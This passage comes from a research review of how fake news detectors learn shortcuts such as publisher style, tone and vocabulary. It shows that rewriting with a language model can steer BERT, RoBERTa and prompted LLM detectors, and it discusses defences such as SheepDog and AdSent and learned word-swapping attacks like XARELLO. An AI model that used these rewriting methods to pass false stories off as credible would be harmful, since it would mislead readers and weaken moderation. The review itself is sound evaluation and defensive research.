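Verma also took models trained on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked. On 1,267 statements, two linear models and DistilBERT had ROC-AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement real, which would be correct 56% of the time.

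These results show that the classifiers had not learned a general way to judge truth. But LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the cleaned ISOT articles, and a single sentence can show little of a publisher's style. The test therefore changes both the source and the type of text. Testing on a collection of full articles would be fairer, although the failed transfers between ISOT and WELFake suggest that the classifiers might do no better.

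Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa on full articles from NELA. Its accuracy was 96.9% when the same publishers appeared in the training and test data. When the test publishers were absent from the training data, accuracy averaged 80.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points, so it depended heavily on which publishers the researchers held out. The gap suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise individual publishers.

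Unreliable publishers may have a style in common, so the 80% that remains isn't necessarily evidence that RoBERTa could recognise unreliable reporting by its content. Potthast and colleagues found signs of this when their style classifier, trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles, classified 74% of left-wing articles as partisan.

### False articles in a trusted style

Verma's results concern distribution shift, since nobody attacked the ISOT models in the study. The deletion experiments are a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because Verma retrained the classifier after removing the words. A classifier trained on the original articles may give "(Reuters)" a very large weight even though other features would be enough to classify them. Adding the tag to a false story might then work like a trigger. If the developer had removed the tag before training, a writer would probably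 have to imitate the agency's style throughout the story.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) changed the facts in articles from a trusted publisher, the New York Times, while keeping its style. Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style. They deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no" from each article and added as many elsewhere, in places where a language model rated them as plausible. They then trained Grover, a large model built to recognise machine-written news, to separate the altered articles from original ones. They also trained it on two tasks involving sentences that a language model had written.

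| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles or articles with one machine-written sentence added | 95% |
| True or false machine-written answers added to CNN articles | 71% |
| Original articles or articles with two negations changed | 53% |
| Original articles or articles with ten negations changed | 65% |

Grover classified sentences far more accurately by who had written them than by whether they were true. Its 71% accuracy on truth was partly due to length, because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%.

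The 53% is a slight underestimate of the detector's ability, because some changes did not make an article false. The researchers checked the altered articles that human readers had mistaken for originals and found that the added negation changed the meaning of only 60%. The readers, who saw the negations highlighted, still did much better than Grover, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.53.

This experiment also qualifies Verma's argument. Grover was trained on both true and false articles from the same publisher, which ISOT lacks, and it still failed. Such articles stop a classifier from using the publisher as a shortcut, but they don't give it the facts. In the test with machine-written answers, a volunteer who could look things up reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for one who could not.

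A classifier trained on ISOT also failed to separate true from false articles written in the same style. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reproduced a published neural network whose accuracy on ISOT was 99.5%. They took excerpts from 100 Reuters articles and 100 New York Times articles published in 2023. They made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics by hand, while keeping the tone and house style. The network's accuracy was 50.7% on the Reuters set and 49.2% on the New York Times set, no better than guessing.

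The network accepted as true 73.5% of the falsified New York Times articles and 71.4% of the unaltered ones, so a false article in the newspaper's style was about as likely to pass as a true one. The separate error rates for Reuters are harder to believe. They imply that the network rejected all 50 unaltered excerpts, but before the editing it had accepted about 73 of the full 100, so it must have accepted at least 23 of those 50.

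Xiao and Mayer's edits come close to steering, since they changed the correct label without changing the style. However, they started from true articles, whereas someone with a false story in a sensational style would have to rewrite it until the classifier labeled it real, which language models can now do automatically.

Systems that consult evidence can have a similar weakness. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) tested a BERT model that judges a claim using ten search results. On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, its F1 over three classes was 0.295 with the claim and 0.298 without it, so the model made no use of the claim it was supposed to check. When the researchers kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, the F1 rose to 0.340 and including the claim helped. On claims from PolitiFact, the model still did better without the claim.

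Recent models may also respond to a publisher's name. A study of eight news outlets, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), reports that vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, have built-in assumptions about the credibility of particular outlets. It describes how someone could exploit these assumptions to make false content look credible or to suppress genuine content. The evidence on style is less complete for the opposite error, in which a detector flags real news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether rewriting genuine entertainment news in a more conventional style would prevent false alarms.

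### Cheap checks for a dataset

Verma recommends several checks for ISOT and any other dataset whose real and fake articles come from different publishers. All the linear experiments together took about 12 minutes on one processor, and the main DistilBERT runs took about half an hour on a laptop's graphics chip.

| Check | What it detects | Result on ISOT |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the metadata alone | Fields that give away the label | F1 of 1.000 |
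| Train on 1% to 2% of the articles | A signal that is suspiciously easy to learn | F1 of 0.933 with 543 articles |
| Count test articles that also occur in training | Scores inflated by memory | 19.37% of test articles |
| Test on new topics or publishers | Reliance on topic or source | Linear F1 of 0.807, DistilBERT 0.259 |
| Match the class balance | A fall in F1 caused by rarer fakes | Linear F1 rises from 0.807 to 0.943 |
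| Compare validation scores with scores on new topics | Failures that ordinary model selection misses | DistilBERT 0.9995 against 0.259 |

The duplicate check finds only exact copies, so lightly edited versions of the same report can remain. Tests on new topics and tests on new publishers also measure different things. All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, so a developer who wants to test for reliance on Reuters style has to add real articles from other publishers.

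Two other checks are based on the words themselves. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) trains a simple classifier on just the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, after removing very common ones such as "the". If the classifier does significantly better than a baseline, the words may reveal the label. This check flagged twelve datasets. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing a simple word-based classifier with the best available model, and reading the simple classifier's most heavily weighted words. On FakeNewsNet, a collection built from fact-checking websites, the simple classifier reached about 78% accuracy from titles alone, while BERT reached 81% from titles and articles. The words weighted most heavily towards "unreliable" were mainly the names of celebrities.

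These checks can reveal a shortcut, but they don't show whether a writer could exploit it, because none of them involves editing an article. Finding that out requires a test like Xiao and Mayer's, which needed only 50 falsified excerpts from each publisher.

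## Rewriting articles with a language model

Xiao and Mayer edited their excerpts by hand, but a language model can change the tone or vocabulary of a whole article for a few cents. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used such rewriting to test misinformation detectors on 16 datasets, and the accuracy of a BERT detector fell from 78.1% to 7.0%. The researchers had also trained the detector on rewritten articles in which the vocabulary revealed the label, so the drop does not measure the effect of rewriting test articles alone.

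### The detectors and the datasets

The datasets contain news articles, rumours and social media posts, with at most 1,000 items from each. Two of the seven detectors pass the frozen representations of BERT or DeBERTa to a small network, which is the only part the researchers trained. Three others, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, use methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The last two are the language models Mistral and Llama 3, which classified each text as true or false without training for the task.

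The researchers built two new datasets from questions with known answers. They had Llama 3 invent a plausible wrong answer to each question, then turned both answers into statements, so a true statement and its false counterpart differ in little besides one fact. With little but facts to go on, BERT did barely better than guessing, classifying 58.5% of the statements correctly in one dataset and 54.5% in the other. It classified 90.5% of the items correctly in a collection of tweets about vaccines.

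### Cues already in the data

The first test concerns four properties that the datasets already contain: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Wan and colleagues labelled each item for these properties automatically, then chose items so that a property was associated with one label in training and with the other in the test. For example, the fake training items might all be negative and the real ones positive, while the test contains only positive fakes and negative real items. Baillargeon and Lamontagne had done the same with length. For comparison, Wan and colleagues also trained each detector on a random sample of the same size.

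On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, reversing the sentiment lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%. But few items fit a reversed pattern, so many of the test sets are tiny. The Pheme figures come from 29 items, and one result that the paper lists as a 100% improvement is a rise from one correct answer to two on a test set of two items.

Choosing items in this way can also unbalance the labels. In one of the new datasets, 914 of the 1,000 statements are neutral in style. If neutral statements all have the same label in training, about nine in ten training items have that label, and most test items have the other label. A detector that ignored style and always gave the more common training label would score about 10%. DeBERTa's fall from 46.7% to 0% on this dataset may therefore be due more to the imbalance than to style.

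### Planting a cue

The second test avoids both problems by creating its own cues. Llama 3 8B rewrote every item, real or fake, in two opposite ways, with instructions to keep the content the same. For vocabulary, the detectors then received these versions:

| Articles | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Real | simple words | complex words |
| Fake | complex words | simple words |

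The researchers repeated the test with the two vocabularies exchanged and averaged the results. They did the same with positive and negative sentiment, with formal and informal tone, and with imitations of young or old and male or female authors. In a further version, the cue was which of three general rewriting prompts had produced the text. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets:

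| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original articles | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting prompt | 17.3% | 11.2% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Vocabulary | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 53.6% |

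### What an accuracy of 7% means

A detector that had learned nothing would get about half of a balanced test right. To be wrong 93% of the time, it needs reliable information about the labels and has to use it backwards. In this test the planted cue always points to the wrong label, so a verdict is wrong exactly when it follows the cue:

accuracy = 1 − share of verdicts that follow the cue

BERT's 7.0% accuracy therefore means that 93% of its verdicts followed the vocabulary. Reversing every verdict would have made it 93% accurate. If the rewriting had merely confused BERT, its accuracy would have moved towards 50%.

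A control experiment in the same paper separates the effects of the rewriting and the pairing. The researchers evaluated the detectors on the rewritten datasets with standard random splits, so that vocabulary was no longer paired with the label. Accuracy averaged 74.3% for BERT and 75.8% for DeBERTa across the 16 datasets. Rewriting thus lowered BERT's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and the reversed pairing lowered it by another 67.

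The scores in the table therefore measure how readily a detector learns a planted cue. They don't show how a detector trained on ordinary articles responds to a rewritten article. To cause a drop like BERT's, an attacker would have to control the vocabulary of the training articles as well as that of their own articles.

Two further experiments confirm that the detectors learned the cue. After training on articles with planted sentiment, DeBERTa became up to 26.7% more accurate at sorting ordinary texts into positive and negative, although its only training labels were "real" and "fake". On the vaccine tweets, the researchers gradually replaced training items with ones that paired cues and labels the same way as the test set. DeBERTa's accuracy rose steeply and approached 100% for most cues, because the cue now predicted the correct label.

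Imitating an author's age or gender had little effect because Llama 3 did it badly. Three experts compared pairs of rewritten texts and almost always recognised which had the more complex vocabulary, but they could not tell which imitated an older author or a woman. In one example, the "male" and "female" versions of a headline differ only in a capital letter and the use of "and" instead of a comma. Llama 3 also often refused to rewrite misinformation when asked to imitate an author. Any refusals left in the data would have revealed which items were fake and made the detectors look more accurate.

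### Why the prompted models seemed robust

The prompted language models were close to guessing from the start, so they had little accuracy to lose. Planted sentiment lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 58.8% to 52.6%, removing about 70% of its margin over 50%. This weakens Wan and colleagues' conclusion that prompted models are robust to shortcuts and may be using deeper signals.

The test also can't reveal a bias in a model that receives no training, because the researchers average over two arrangements of the test articles. A model that tends to call negative articles fake might score 70% when the fake articles are negative and 40% when the real ones are, which averages to 55%. Each version of each article appears once across the two arrangements, so the average is the model's accuracy on all the rewritten articles. The results of the control experiment confirm this, since they also average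 54.3% for Mistral and 56.9% for Llama 3 with altered vocabulary.

### Whether the articles stayed true or false

All of this assumes that rewriting doesn't change whether an article is true. To check this, three experts judged whether pairs of texts described the same facts. Half of the 200 pairs were an original and its rewrite, and the other half were texts matched at random. On average, the experts gave the expected answer for 91.2% of the pairs.

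This support is weaker than it sounds, because randomly matched texts are easy to tell apart. On average, about 18 of 200 answers were unexpected. If all of them concerned rewritten articles, the experts saw changed facts in 18% of those articles. The least faithful prompt asked for a news story based on the original text. Given this prompt, the model expanded one sentence about hostages in a Sydney café into a report with an invented time of day and a gunman "among the hostages". However, changes on this scale could not explain an accuracy of 7%, and accuracy in the control experiment stayed close to its original level.

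### Rewriting as a repair

The proposed repair uses the same tool in reverse. Llama 3 rewrites every text before the detector sees it, both in training and in use. It can paraphrase the text, summarise its facts, or make its sentiment neutral. BERT's accuracy changed as follows:

| Planted cue | No repair | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting prompt | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
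| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Vocabulary | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

Paraphrasing worked well against planted vocabulary, presumably because Llama 3 replaced both the simple and the complex words with its own usual ones. It did little against planted sentiment, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Summaries did better, but accuracy was still 40.0%, so 60% of the verdicts followed the sentiment. Rewriting lowered accuracy by two to four percentage points where the cue had hardly been present. Combining methods helped in a test of DeBERTa on the vaccine tweets with planted sentiment. Accuracy was 44.8% with neutral sentiment, 58.0% with summaries and 69.2% with both.

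The paper reports improvements of up to 838%. That figure comes from the DISC detector, whose accuracy under planted vocabulary rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. The calculation divides the gain by the starting value:

(63.9 − 6.8) / 6.8 ≈ 8.4, or about 840%

(The small difference comes from rounding.) A percentage improvement looks large when the starting value is near zero. If DISC had guessed at random after the repair, its accuracy would have been 50%, a 635% improvement by the same calculation. The repaired detector was still 14.5 percentage points less accurate than it was on the original articles.

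Llama 3 both added and removed the cues, so the experiment doesn't show how well the removal would work on articles that another model or a person had rewritten.

### Publisher styles and ordinary detectors

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had run a more realistic test two years earlier. They trained detectors on unaltered articles and rewrote only the test articles. The cue was publisher style, which detectors readily learn from collections such as ISOT. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrote the fake articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. PolitiFact and GossipCop are collections of political and celebrity news, while LUN contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table gives macro F1, in percent, before and after rewriting:

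| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

Rewriting can therefore steer ordinary detectors, though far less than the 7% suggests. The prompted models were not robust in this test, and Llama 2 had the largest fall, 38.3 points on LUN. Its scores on GossipCop and LUN are below one third, which is possible only if it misclassified more than half of the articles. Nobody had trained it on a planted cue, so it must have already associated a sober style with truth. Every rewritten article in this test worked against that association, whereas Wan and colleagues' averaging cancelled out its effect.

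The fall in F1 combines two kinds of error, fake articles classified as real and real articles classified as fake, and only the first helps someone spreading false stories. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with other publishers' styles. On LUN, rewriting the fake articles in the style of the New York Times instead of CNN changed RoBERTa's F1 by about one point. Rewriting the real articles in the style of The Sun, a British tabloid, instead of the National Enquirer raised it by about 16 points, from 52.5 to 68.3. So at least half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss on LUN probably came from real news rewritten in tabloid style. The comparison doesn't show how many rewritten fake articles were classified as real, because the CNN and New York Times styles may disguise them equally well.

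Wu and colleagues' repair, called SheepDog, adds versions of each training article in different tones. GPT-3.5 rewrites the article once in a sober tone and once in a sensational or emotional one, and training penalises the detector if its verdict changes. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q:

D(p, q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The penalty is zero when the detector assigns the original and the sober version the same probability of being fake. If it assigns 90% to the original and 40% to the sober version, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or 0.55. SheepDog also learns to predict why an article is fake, using reasons supplied by GPT-3.5.

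On the rewritten LUN articles, SheepDog raised RoBERTa's F1 from 52.5 to 85.6. F1 was 53.3 without the rewritten training articles and 84.8 without the reasons, so almost all of the gain came from the rewriting. The gains were smaller on PolitiFact (76.2 to 81.0) and GossipCop (71.0 to 74.5). F1 on unaltered LUN articles also rose, from 82.1 to 93.0. The LUN test articles come from publishers absent from the training data, so SheepDog helped against both distribution shift and steering. However, GPT-3.5 wrote both the attacks and the rewritten training articles, which may have made the attacks easier to resist.

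### Which tone helps a false story

SheepDog was less resistant to changes in sentiment. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to rewrite real articles in a negative tone and fake ones in a positive tone. On PolitiFact, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 and SheepDog's from 89.9 to 78.4. The F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, which they prompted without fine-tuning, fell from 72.7 to 67.7.

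They then gave all the articles the same tone and recorded how Llama 3.1's verdicts changed. These are the results for GossipCop, counting only articles it had originally classified correctly:

| New tone | Fake articles that changed to "real" | Real articles that changed to "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 of 267 (10%) | 260 of 633 (41%) |
| Negative | 34 of 267 (13%) | 299 of 633 (47%) |
| Neutral | 128 of 267 (48%) | 81 of 633 (13%) |

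A neutral tone helped false stories pass as true, and a positive or negative tone made true stories look false. For someone spreading false news, the relevant attack accuracy is 48%, the share of previously caught fakes that passed after neutral rewriting. However, Llama 3.1 was a poor detector to begin with, catching only 267 of the 792 fakes. Neutral rewriting also made it catch 62 fakes it had missed before, so the total it caught fell only to 201.

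Tahmasebi and colleagues attribute this bias towards neutral articles to current detectors in general, but some of their own results contradict this. When they made the GossipCop articles neutral, SheepDog caught 96% of the fakes but also wrongly flagged 93% of the real articles, so neutral wording would not have helped a false story evade it. As with length, the direction of change that helps a false story evade detection depends on the detector.

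Only one expert checked the facts, comparing 30 rewritten articles with their originals. The expert found no factual changes in the ten neutral articles, but found some in three of the ten negative ones, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Some of the real articles in the first attack may therefore have become false, and RoBERTa may have been right to flag them.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' fix, AdSent, rewrites every article to be neutral before training and before classification, much like one of Wan and colleagues' methods. Its F1 on neutral PolitiFact articles was 87.8, compared with 83.0 for SheepDog. It also did better against the publisher-style attacks, by four or five articles out of 90. But AdSent is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, while SheepDog is a far smaller RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues did not report results for Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on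 the original articles, so the advantage may come from the larger model rather than the neutral text.

### Confident errors

A platform might ask human moderators to review only the articles a detector is unsure about. That works if the detector's confidence falls when it starts making mistakes. In November 2026, Singh, Goyal and Sharma tested this in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, using prompted versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They used Wu and colleagues' three datasets and four combinations of publishers.

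Accuracy on the original articles ranged from 58.5% to 88.7%. Under the most damaging combination, it fell to between 31% and 41% for all nine pairs of model and dataset. As with Llama 2, accuracy below 50% suggests an association the models already had.

To compare confidence with accuracy, the researchers sorted the verdicts into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

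ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

Suppose a model is 90% confident about 100 articles and gets 60 right, and is 70% confident about another 100 and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. Llama 3's ECE on LUN was an almost perfect 0.016 for the original articles and averaged 0.335 for the rewritten ones. The researchers also recorded a provisional prediction after each layer of the network. The models became overconfident in the upper layers, and the final layers corrected this for original articles but not for rewritten ones.

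Singh and colleagues also tested general tones without naming a publisher. Sensational and emotional versions raised the ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral and objective ones changed it by at most 0.10. They describe the neutral and objective versions as largely harmless, but they report only combined scores for real and fake articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues' counts show that a neutral tone can let many fakes through even when it causes few errors on real news. Singh and colleagues also note that sensational rewriting might make the models worse at any task. They could check this by having the models classify the same articles by topic.

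None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026 or one that could look up a claim, so the results may not apply to such systems.

### Attackers who learn about a detector

The tone and publisher attacks need no queries, because the writer guesses which style the detector will treat as credible. XARELLO, the word-swapping program by Przybyła and colleagues, is instead trained by attacking one detector that had ordinary training for its task. A network learns to predict how far each of 20 candidate replacements at each position in the text will move that detector towards an error.

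When XARELLO attacks a new text, it stops learning and picks the replacement with the largest predicted effect. For short texts, it favours light edits by first making ten attempts with at most five replacements each, and only later allowing up to 50.

XARELLO learns to attack one version of one detector. In their later work on rewording attacks, Przybyła and colleagues point out that this learning may be impossible if the owner updates the detector frequently. Frequent updates would be less effective against a change of tone, because a new version trained on similar articles would probably still associate the same tone with credibility.
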